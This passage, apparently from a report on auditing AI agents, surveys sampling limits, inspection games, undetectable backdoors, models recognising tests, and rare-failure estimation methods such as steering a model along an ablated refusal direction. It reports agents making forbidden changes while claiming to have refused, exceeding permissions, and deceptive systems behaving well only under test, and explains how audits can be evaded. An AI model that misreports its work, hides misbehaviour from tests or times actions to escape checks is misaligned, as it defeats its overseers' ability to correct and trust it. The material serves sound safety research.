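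### Agents that fail on some tasks, some of the time

The Pentium's failures were completely predictable from the two numbers being divided, but an AI agent may behave well in one run of a dangerous task and cause damage in the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured this variation in 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems.

Each run started with a fresh copy of the company's database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded any irreversible change outside the task's scope. Deletions and messages sent to outsiders counted as irreversible. So did changes made without a required authorisation, since resetting the data does not supply the missing approval. In the main task, the agent had to stop and wait for a committee to approve a change. Every model family tested caused damage on this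 task at least once.

This method doesn't rely on an agent's account of its own work, which can be false. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused.

No model caused damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. For each pair of model and task that had produced damage at least once, Khurdi calculated how often a single run would have been clean. The average was 80% across the 13 such pairs in the development pool, so an auditor who ran each pair once would miss most of the problems.

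Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, the one requiring approval. It did so in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%. At that rate, an auditor would have to run the task 18 times for a 95% chance of seeing any damage. But five failures in 32 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 33%, so the auditor could need as few as eight runs or as many as about 55.

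These failures were concentrated in one task but occurred randomly across its runs, so an audit can miss them by leaving out that task or by running it too few times. Suppose Opus 4.6 causes damage in 5 of every 32 runs of the approval task and never on the other 19 tasks. The table compares several ways of testing the model.

| Audit | Total runs | Chance of seeing damage |
|---|---|---|
| One random task, once | 1 | 0.8% |
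| One random task, 18 times | 18 | 5% |
| 18 different random tasks, once each | 18 | 14% |
| All 20 tasks, once each | 20 | 16% |
| The approval task, 18 times | 18 | 95% |
| All 20 tasks, 18 times each | 360 | 95% |

An auditor who has only 18 runs and doesn't know where the problem is should spread them over different tasks, because repeating the wrong task can't reveal it. If the auditor already suspects the approval task, it should get all 18 runs. If the model failed on that task every time, as the Pentium does on its bad pairs, running each task once would be enough to find the problem.

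Khurdi concludes that testing tasks before release cannot certify an agent, and recommends checking each action when the agent commits to it. The results support this conclusion strongly for audits that run each task once, but less well for audits with many repeats, since 360 automatically scored runs are affordable and would probably have found Opus 4.6's problem. The harder problem is that a deployed agent will face tasks that are not among the 20.

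The study also has less statistical power than its title suggests. Before testing three further models, Khurdi decided that confirming the miss rate would require at least eight damaging pairs, but those models produced only five. Their average miss rate was 57.5%, or 49.4% when pairs with more damage count for more. The 80% figure comes from the models Khurdi used while designing the tasks, and the results for Opus 4.6 were exploratory. Finding no task that always failed among five damaging pairs is weak evidence that such tasks are rare, because up to 45% of damaging pairs could be of that kind, at 95% confidence.

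Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage some of the time, because tasks that always or never failed would have made it hard to study variation between runs. The results therefore can't show how common such failures are in real work, where more tasks might be safe or reliably dangerous.

The 80% figure may be too low in one respect, because it includes only pairs that caused damage at least once in eight runs. A pair that causes damage in 1% of runs has about a 92% chance of causing none in eight runs. It would then be left out of the average, even though a single run would miss the damage 99% of the time.

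## Failures placed where the sample is unlikely to look

Some failures are deliberately placed where a sample is unlikely to include them, whereas nobody chose which divisions the Pentium would get wrong or which of Khurdi's runs would cause damage. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied deliberate violations of treaties that limit weapons production or ban nuclear tests. A country that wants to cheat can tamper with whatever the inspectors sample from, so Dresher treated sampling as a game between an inspector and a violator. Researchers have since applied such games to accounting, insurance and pollution control, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in *Inspection games*.

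### One defect among N items

Suppose an inspector can read n of N items, and an opponent places one defect among them. The opponent knows how the inspector draws the sample, but not which items it will include.

Every way of drawing the sample gives each item i some probability, π_i, of inclusion. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of items in the sample, and the inspector always reads n, so

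π_1 + π_2 + … + π_N = n

If an inspector checks n of N items, the average probability that an item is checked is n/N. The probabilities can't all be above their average, so at least one item has a probability of n/N or less. If the opponent puts the defect in that item, the inspector finds it with probability at most n/N.

A uniform random sample gives every item a probability n/N of being checked, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one hiding place over another. No other plan can guarantee the inspector a better chance, but for the AI agent's auditor that chance is only 0.03%.

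Any plan that favours some items leaves others less protected. If the auditor always reads the 1,000 largest payments and picks the other 2,000 at random from the rest, the chance of reading any particular smaller payment falls to 0.02%, so an opponent who knows the plan will use a smaller payment.

The result extends to several defects. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a version by Ruckle in which a spy acts on b of N days and an inspector checks n of the N days. Both sides do best by choosing their days uniformly at random, and the inspector then catches nb/N acts on average.

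The proof treats every defect as equally bad. When violations are more profitable in some places than in others, the inspector should check those places more often. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes that the violations then concentrate in the same places.

### An opponent who watches the inspections

In Dresher's game, the inspections happen one at a time. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it with a smuggler who can make one attempt and a customs inspector who has a fixed number of inspections. The smuggler knows that number and sees each inspection as it happens.

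If the smuggler has to act at some point, watching the inspector doesn't help, as long as the inspector inspects each day with probability equal to the number of inspections left divided by the number of days left. With n inspections over N days, the chance of catching the smuggler is still n/N.

Watching does help a smuggler who is free to give up. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two days and tosses a coin to choose the day. The smuggler waits to see whether the inspector comes on the first day. If so, the second day is safe and the smuggler goes then. If not, the inspector must be coming on the second day, so the smuggler stays at home. The smuggler succeeds half the time and never gets caught.

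The inspector can reduce this advantage by often saving the inspection for later. Suppose the inspector values catching the smuggler at 1, no attempt at 1/2 and a successful crossing at 0. The inspector should then come on the first day a third of the time, and a smuggler who waits will succeed a third of the time.

If an auditor uses a fixed quota of checks during the year and the people under audit can tell when it has run out, they can act after the last check without being sampled. Drawing the sample from a completed log prevents this, because all the actions come before the draw.

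### When random checks deter

A small chance of catching a cheat can still be enough to put the cheat off. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, D the penalty if caught and q the probability of getting caught. Someone who cares only about average results will find that cheating pays if

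(1 − q)G > qD

To deter this person, q must be at least G/(G + D). Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty.

Suppose an employee can slip fake payments of $100 into the agent's 10 million payments, and the auditor reads 3,000 of them at random at the end of the year. If the auditor finds a fake, the employee has to return the money and also suffers a penalty worth $500,000, including the loss of a career. A single fake payment has a 0.03% chance of being found, so the expected gain is almost $100 and the expected penalty is $150. If the employee steals $1 million through 10,000 fake payments, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the expected gain is about $50,000 and the expected penalty about $475,000. The expected penalty is larger than the expected gain for any other number of fake payments too.

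With a penalty of $100,000, the audit would limit the theft but not prevent it. The employee's best choice would be to make about 2,300 fake payments, which would bring in about $65,500 on average after allowing for the penalty. The auditor would catch this employee about half the time.

In Becker's own version, offenders keep the gain G even when caught, but pay a fine f. Cheating is then profitable on average if G is more than qf, so halving the number of checks and doubling the fine deters a risk-neutral offender just as well and costs less. The extreme form of this policy is very rare checks with enormous penalties.

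This may not work in practice. Becker cites studies of serious crimes in the US in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect on offending than the size of the punishment. If cheats respond the same way, a 0.03% chance of a huge penalty will deter them less than the formula predicts.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that wrongly punishing innocent people weakens deterrence as much as wrongly clearing guilty ones, because it reduces what people gain by obeying the rules. Suppose inspectors clear 30% of the guilty people they examine and punish 10% of the innocent ones. Cheating then raises an examined person's chance of punishment from 10% to 70%, so the expected penalty rises by only 60% of the full penalty.

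The people under inspection may also learn to recognise the inspectors. Avenhaus calculates how often a transport company should check tickets. A passenger is indifferent between paying and cheating when the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that happens when the company checks one trip in 20. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often spotted the inspectors before they could check anyone.

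### A single decisive cheat

The employee could also make $1 million from a single action, such as emailing the company's source code to a competitor. If the email looks like any other in the log, the auditor has a 0.03% chance of reading it. By the formula, the penalty would have to be about $3.3 billion to deter the employee. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and almost any employee would be in that position.

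A random audit can encourage this kind of cheating. If the employee faces the same $500,000 penalty either way, stealing $1 million in 10,000 small payments is a bad bet, and taking it in one email is a good one. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the general problem as *marginal deterrence*. If the punishment for a small offence is already as severe as possible, it gives the offender no reason to avoid a larger one.

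Now suppose the employee leaves the next day for a country that will not extradite anyone. No penalty can follow, so D is zero, and the employee keeps the money even if the auditor reads all 10 million actions at the end of the year. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be an action that left nobody able to correct the agent or shut it down.

In such cases, the inspector has to find the violation before it takes effect. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses treaties with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the treaty fails in its purpose. If the critical time is a day, a yearly audit will almost always find the violation too late.

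Another approach is to punish dangerous acts before they lead to harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a regulator can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank instead of waiting for the tank to burst. The expected harm from a bad tank is less than the harm from a spill, so the fine can be smaller and the company is more likely to be able to afford it. Similarly, the employee's company could punish staff for copying source code they don't need. This only works if the decisive act requires some earlier step that an inspector can recognise.

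All of this assumes an opponent who weighs gains against penalties. A company can retrain an AI agent or withdraw it from use, but it may not know whether the prospect of either affects what the agent does.

### A hidden trigger that testing cannot find

In the cases so far, an inspector with enough time could find the defect by reading all N items, and could find it sooner with a good guess about its location. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some deliberately placed failures, no computationally feasible method of choosing test inputs will work.

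Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But a dishonest company could have given the model a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes its decision when an application contains a secret trigger, and could then sell guaranteed approvals. Random spot-checks miss the backdoor because applications with the trigger are rare.

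The theorem concerns *classifiers*, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It states that a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored one with two properties:

- With a secret key, the trainer can take any input and change it very slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants.
- Without the key, no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, except with negligible probability.

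The first property means that a tiny change can get any loan application approved. The second means that the backdoored model is about as accurate as the original on ordinary applications, so its measured failure rate will look normal. Even testers who have seen examples of triggered inputs cannot produce a new one, whereas an auditor who finds one failed refund in Icelandic krónur can easily find the rest.

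"Efficient" means that the tester's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. If a tester had to guess a secret of 128 random bits and made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe, its chance of success would be about one in 800 billion.

The theorem assumes that secure *digital signatures* exist, the codes that let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Nobody has proved that any signature scheme is secure, but much of the internet's security relies on them. If the assumption is wrong, the proof fails, but backdoors might still be hard to find.

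The theorem assumes a dishonest trainer, and the harm occurs only when someone with the key supplies a triggered input. It doesn't show that any real model has a backdoor, or that ordinary training could produce one by accident. It also leaves open whether an inspector could find the backdoor by examining the model's internal workings. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such an inspection would also fail for two specific training methods, under further cryptographic assumptions. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend that result to networks trained by any method, if the developer then scrambles the network's code in a particular way. With an additional assumption, they also cover language models. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

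A bank cannot rule out a backdoor by testing more applications, even if it chooses them cleverly. It might still protect itself by checking how the company trained the model, or by disrupting a backdoor without finding it.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system that can tell tests from real use can behave differently under inspection, even without a secret key. Even if the auditor draws test cases perfectly at random, the sample then comes from a distribution in which the system behaves well. By the argument about changing inputs, the results put no limit on what it does elsewhere.

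Suppose a system never fails when it recognises a test, and fails at a rate r when it takes a case to be real. If it recognises a share t of the tests, its failure rate on the tests is (1 − t)r. The limit after n clean cases then needs the same correction as for an inspector who misses failures, with 1 − t in place of the judge's sensitivity:

r ≤ 3/(n(1 − t))

Only the tests that the system fails to recognise provide any evidence. For 3,000 clean tests, the limits are as follows.

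| Share of tests recognised | Tests taken for real use | 95% limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29% | 2,130 | 0.14% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 3 | almost 100% |

AI developers have found that their models often suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Anthropic also chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. It explained that the model had often mentioned being tested and that it did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

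Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic measured this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was considering whether it was in a test. In a breakdown by individual turns, the model voiced suspicion in 1.1% and showed only unspoken suspicion in 6.5%, so counting only what it wrote would have missed most of the suspicion.

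This also makes it hard to interpret a drop in how often a model mentions being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Forkast reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the new model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might just be harder to see.

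The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on one test. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. But according to Transformer, Astra also mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested. Apollo concluded from its own tests of Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment tests.

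None of this shows that the models behave worse when they think a case is real, since a model that always behaves well could also notice that a scenario looks artificial. If Mythos Preview recognised only 29% of each kind of test, the table shows that the limit on its failure rate would barely change.

The average can be misleading, though, because models probably don't recognise every kind of test equally often. Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to suspect a test when the scenario was unusual. Tests for catastrophic behaviour tend to be unusual, since they have to give the model an opportunity that rarely arises in ordinary work. A model that recognises 29% of tests overall could therefore recognise nearly all the tests for catastrophic behaviour.

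An auditor can avoid the problem by sampling from a log of real use, where the model has already acted in real conditions. But the chance of finding a single bad action is then 0.03% again, and the harm may already have happened by the time the auditor looks.

### Why a deceptive system might still give itself away

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers deceptive systems, meaning harmful ones that pretend to be safe during testing. It argues that even a system that is extremely good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for a real opportunity occasionally, and may then do something catastrophic. A deceptive system therefore has a higher failure rate on tests than a benign one, which has no reason to attempt a catastrophic action and is very unlikely to do anything so complex by accident.

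The difference between a deceptive system's failure rate on tests and a benign system's may be too small to find by sampling. Suppose a deceptive system mistakes one test in a million for real use, and acts on one in 1,000 of those mistakes. Its failure rate on tests is one in a billion, so an auditor would need 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But if the benign system's rate is one in a billion billion, the deceptive system is a billion times more likely to fail. A method that could estimate such tiny probabilities without observing a failure could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still tell the two apart.

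The Alignment Research Center also points out that a harmful system could pass tests without recognising them, because it will probably be used for much longer than it is tested. An agent that takes a catastrophic action once in a million actions, at random, would almost certainly pass an audit of 3,000 cases, but would take about ten such actions in a year. Here too, the failure rate on tests is above zero, so a good enough estimate of it would reveal the danger.

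The reply depends on a detector that can recognise catastrophic actions. If the detector catches only a small share of them, the estimate will be too low, but a deceptive system will still look different from a benign one. If it can never detect certain catastrophic actions, and the system can identify which ones, the system could cause a catastrophe while appearing harmless. The estimate also cannot distinguish the two kinds of system if a benign one triggers false alarms more often than a deceptive one makes mistakes.

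The argument is weakest when a system waits to misbehave until a particular event that the testers do not know about or cannot imitate. The system then never has to judge whether an ordinary case is a test, so it cannot misjudge one. Its failure rate on tests could be as low as a benign system's, so even a precise estimate of that rate might not reveal the difference. To detect such a system, the Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimates that include the system's own information about the situations it will meet.

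## Estimating failure rates too small to sample

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean cases if the auditor samples uniformly. Researchers have developed three ways to estimate such rates from far fewer. *Importance sampling* draws cases from places where failures are more common, then adjusts the estimate to correct for that bias. *Extrapolation* measures how close the system comes to failing on ordinary cases and extends the pattern to rarer ones. *Mechanistic estimation* calculates the failure rate from the system's inner workings, without needing to observe a failure.

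### Importance sampling

As before, let A(x) be the probability that the auditor draws input x, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Now suppose the auditor draws from a different distribution, B. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by B(x) leaves the total unchanged:

p = Σ A(x) f(x) = Σ B(x) × [A(x)/B(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from B in which each failure counts as its *weight*, A(x)/B(x), instead of 1. The auditor draws n cases from B, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. If B gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the system can fail, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it averages to p over many repetitions.

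Suppose 100 of the agent's 10 million actions are bad, and all 100 are among the 80,000 irreversible ones. A uniform sample of 3,000 actions has a 97% chance of containing none of them. If the auditor draws all 3,000 from the irreversible actions, the sample will contain about four. Each irreversible action is now 125 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling, so its weight is 1/125, or 0.008. Four failures give an estimate of 4 × 0.008/3,000, or 0.00107%, which is close to the true rate of 0.001%. The auditor would have to read about 375,000 uniformly sampled actions to find as many failures.

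Suppose another 100 bad actions are changes to settings files, which the log classes as reversible, so B never selects them. The true failure rate doubles, but the estimate stays at about 0.001%. If all the bad actions are settings changes, the auditor finds nothing and the estimate is zero. A uniform sample of 3,000 with no failures would have put an upper bound of 0.1% on the overall rate, whereas B's sample bounds only the rate among irreversible actions.

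A cautious auditor might draw 1,500 actions from the irreversible group and 1,500 from the rest. Every action has some chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased. But the auditor has only a 1.5% chance of drawing any of the 100 bad settings changes. In the other 98.5% of such audits, the estimate averages about half the true failure rate. When the auditor does draw one, its weight of 1.98 adds 0.066 percentage points to the estimate, making it more than 30 times the true rate. These errors cancel only over thousands of audits, so being unbiased doesn't make the estimate from a single audit accurate.

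### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Researchers can make a language model's failures more common by altering the model itself. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. In their test of 313 harmful requests, some harmful replies appeared only after thousands of tries. Drawing that many replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so they draw replies from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and reweight them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

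The weights are easy to calculate. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. The weight is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy.

To make the unsafe copy, the researchers run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and compare its average internal activity on the two sets. The difference gives a "refusal direction", and partly removing it while the model writes makes the model less likely to refuse. If too much is removed, the copy writes replies that the original would almost never write, which are little use for estimating how the original behaves. The researchers therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They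 choose the best combination using a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 replies from the unsafe copy, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to leading questions, and its advantage was largest where these were rare.

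Angell and colleagues left out of this comparison any request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so the match is untested for failure rates below about one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are much lower. For one question, they put the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which the ordinary samples can neither confirm nor refute.

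An accurate estimate for one prompt can also be a poor guide to very similar prompts. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer tries. The overall failure rate p is the average of f(x) over everything users might type, so a single rewording like this could add more to p than thousands of prompts with tiny failure rates.

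The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful replies, so it has the same sensitivity problem as any other audit.

### Better samplers in late 2026

Angell and colleagues build their unsafe copies from examples of the behaviour they want to measure, but there may be no examples of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the copy to fail. They guide the training with a *surrogate*, a score that gives useful feedback even before any failure has occurred. If the feared event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, the surrogate might reward the copy for making the delete command more likely. In many of the resulting attempts, the copy will lack the permissions and fail to delete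 anything, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate.

The harder part is keeping the weights under control. A reply's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the copy makes each token of a 50-token harmful reply 10% less likely than the original does, that reply's weight is about 190. The copy may produce plenty of failures and still give a poor estimate, because it rarely writes the ones that matter most. Yang and colleagues express this by splitting the estimate's variance into two parts. If r is the share of the copy's replies that are failures, the variance divided by p² is

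(1 − r)/(nr) + χ²/(nr)

The first part is large when failures are still scarce. In the second, χ² measures how much the copy distorts the relative frequencies of different failures. In the irreversible-actions example, r is 0.125% and χ² is zero, so the typical error after 3,000 draws is about 52% of p. A perfect copy would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every reply would then have a weight of exactly p, so one draw would be enough, but building such a copy would require already knowing p.

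To limit χ², the method penalises the copy for drifting from the original, and increases the penalty when the weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events, using the small model GPT-2 and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the reply, so the researchers could calculate accurate reference rates from the models' token probabilities, down to one in a billion. For rates below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the copy's training included. With 128 replies from a trained copy of GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

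An error of that size is tolerable if the auditor otherwise cannot tell one in 100 million from one in a trillion. But these tests favoured the method, because the surrogate for a token appearing was that token's probability. Nobody has such a direct score for "the agent sabotages a safety test". In preliminary experiments, the errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can be well-behaved even when the copy has missed some kinds of failure. If the copy has learned only one way to fail, the failures in the sample may all have similar weights, and the estimate will look stable even though it leaves out the failures that would have had large weights. A competing method that explores by making small changes to a reply found no failures for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

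*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the unsafe copy of the model. The method starts many replies with the original model, pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they look to end in failure. It copies those that look more likely to fail and drops some of the others, while keeping the total weight in each group the same. For example, an unfinished reply with a weight of 1/1,000 that is alone in its group might become ten copies with a weight of 1/10,000 each. The copies then continue independently, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that failed.

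This estimate is unbiased with any grouping, but it is useful only if the groups are informative. The best versions grouped replies by the model's internal activity early on, and later by a score for the harmful behaviour. With random groups, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a small story-writing model that gave a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. Ordinary sampling would return an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. Angell and colleagues' method returned zero in 11% of runs, but its estimates varied somewhat more from run to run than ordinary sampling's would have. The best version of the new method returned zero in 3% of runs and needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Halving the number of samples is only a small improvement for an auditor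 who can collect less than a thousandth of the samples required.

Liu and colleagues' most useful test for auditors was to change the definition of failure after sampling. For another prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true failure rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and reused the old samples. The best versions of their method were still within about 2% of the new true rate. The estimate from the unsafe copy was 58% too low because the researchers had steered the copy towards stories that met the old definition, and it seldom wrote stories that met only the new one. An auditor who looks for one kind of catastrophe and faces another would have the same problem, with no reference rate to check against.

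### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling deliberately makes a system fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation relies on near misses instead. A conventional audit doesn't identify these because it records only whether each case passed, and two prompts that both passed can have very different chances of failing next time.

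In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those chances to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Their *Gumbel-tail method* works as follows.

1. Measure the failure probability f(x) for each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log f(x)), which rises as failure becomes more likely.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above each one.
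4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds.

Setting S(ψ) equal to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. If one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, the forecast rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts (n) | Score that one in n exceeds | Corresponding chance of failure |
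|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts, sampling one reply to each, might see no failures. According to the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 prompts will probably include one for which about a fifth of replies are failures.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, known as the Gumbel case, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. Other distributions have tails that fall faster or more slowly, and the line eventually stops fitting them.

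Jones and colleagues tested the method with AI-written prompts for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which suggests that most prompts are of little use for predicting the worst ones.

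When the Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong, though, they could be far off. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute to calculate from a model's token probabilities. But a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. Angell and colleagues see their estimator as a remedy because it can give the probability that a model produces any reply the judge considers harmful.

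### Failures that leave no trace in the sample

The method cannot predict a failure whose cause does not affect any of the sampled cases. One example is the agent that fails on every refund in Icelandic krónur, which is one request in 100,000. If the auditor scores 1,000 random requests, there is a 99% chance that none of them involves krónur. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary requests. From the line through those scores, the auditor might forecast that the riskiest of the next million requests will have a 0.1% chance of failure. Those million requests will include about ten refunds in krónur, and the agent will fail on all of them.

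Better statistics would not help, because two agents could behave identically on ordinary requests even if only one of them mishandles krónur. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecasts assume that the tail stays straight all the way to the size of the deployment and that the sample includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores. The second assumption can fail even if the sample is drawn from the right distribution, because a rare kind of input may be missing by chance.

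The forecast error has several sources. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A missing kind of input makes it too low, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

These problems also arise with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that chatbot users had sent and a filter had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, 250 prompts were used to forecast the chance for the riskiest of another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

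They solve this by changing the model so that the forecasts are more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They make a forecast from the test set, compare it with the simulated deployment and adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could become predictable by failing more often on ordinary inputs, so they allow only adjustments that would lower an input's risk.

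In an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. For the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error of one small model by a median factor of 3.3.

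Schwarzer and Niekum designed the two main experiments so that the small test set would usually lack a rare kind of input. The results therefore show that training can make common inputs informative about rare ones, but the rare kind has to appear somewhere in the larger training set. If a developer never thought of refunds in krónur and has no examples of them, training has no forecast error to correct.

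### Small probabilities from a network's activations

A third approach uses information from inside the network. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a simple version of the problem. They fed eight types of random token strings, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model assigning one particular token the highest probability of coming next.

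The researchers first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to measure the true rate at which it output each token. They then chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs. Even at the highest of these rates, ordinary sampling with that budget would produce the token less than once on average.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for input strings that made the target token more likely. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the network's internal activity and calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the target token. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the 512 numbers that the network computes just before choosing a token into two components. It then combines the first component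 from each run with the second component from every run. With n runs, this gives n² artificial examples, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion.

Multiplying the rates of two conditions to estimate how often both hold assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose an event requires two conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. If they are independent, both hold for one input in a million. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in 1,000, and the estimate is 1,000 times too low. If they never occur together, the event is impossible.

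Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by activation extrapolation. Both did better than the best single guess for all the tokens, which stood in for ordinary sampling. The simpler form of activation extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than that guess.

Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because it does not have to find an input that causes the failure. They illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But if the outputs behave like random bits, the probability of any particular output is 1 in 2^256. An estimator of this kind might therefore detect a hidden trigger that no search could find.

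The experiment differs greatly from real use. Its inputs were strings of independent random tokens, whereas the words in real prompts depend on one another. It also treated a single token as the failure, but a catastrophic action by an agent might take hundreds of steps.

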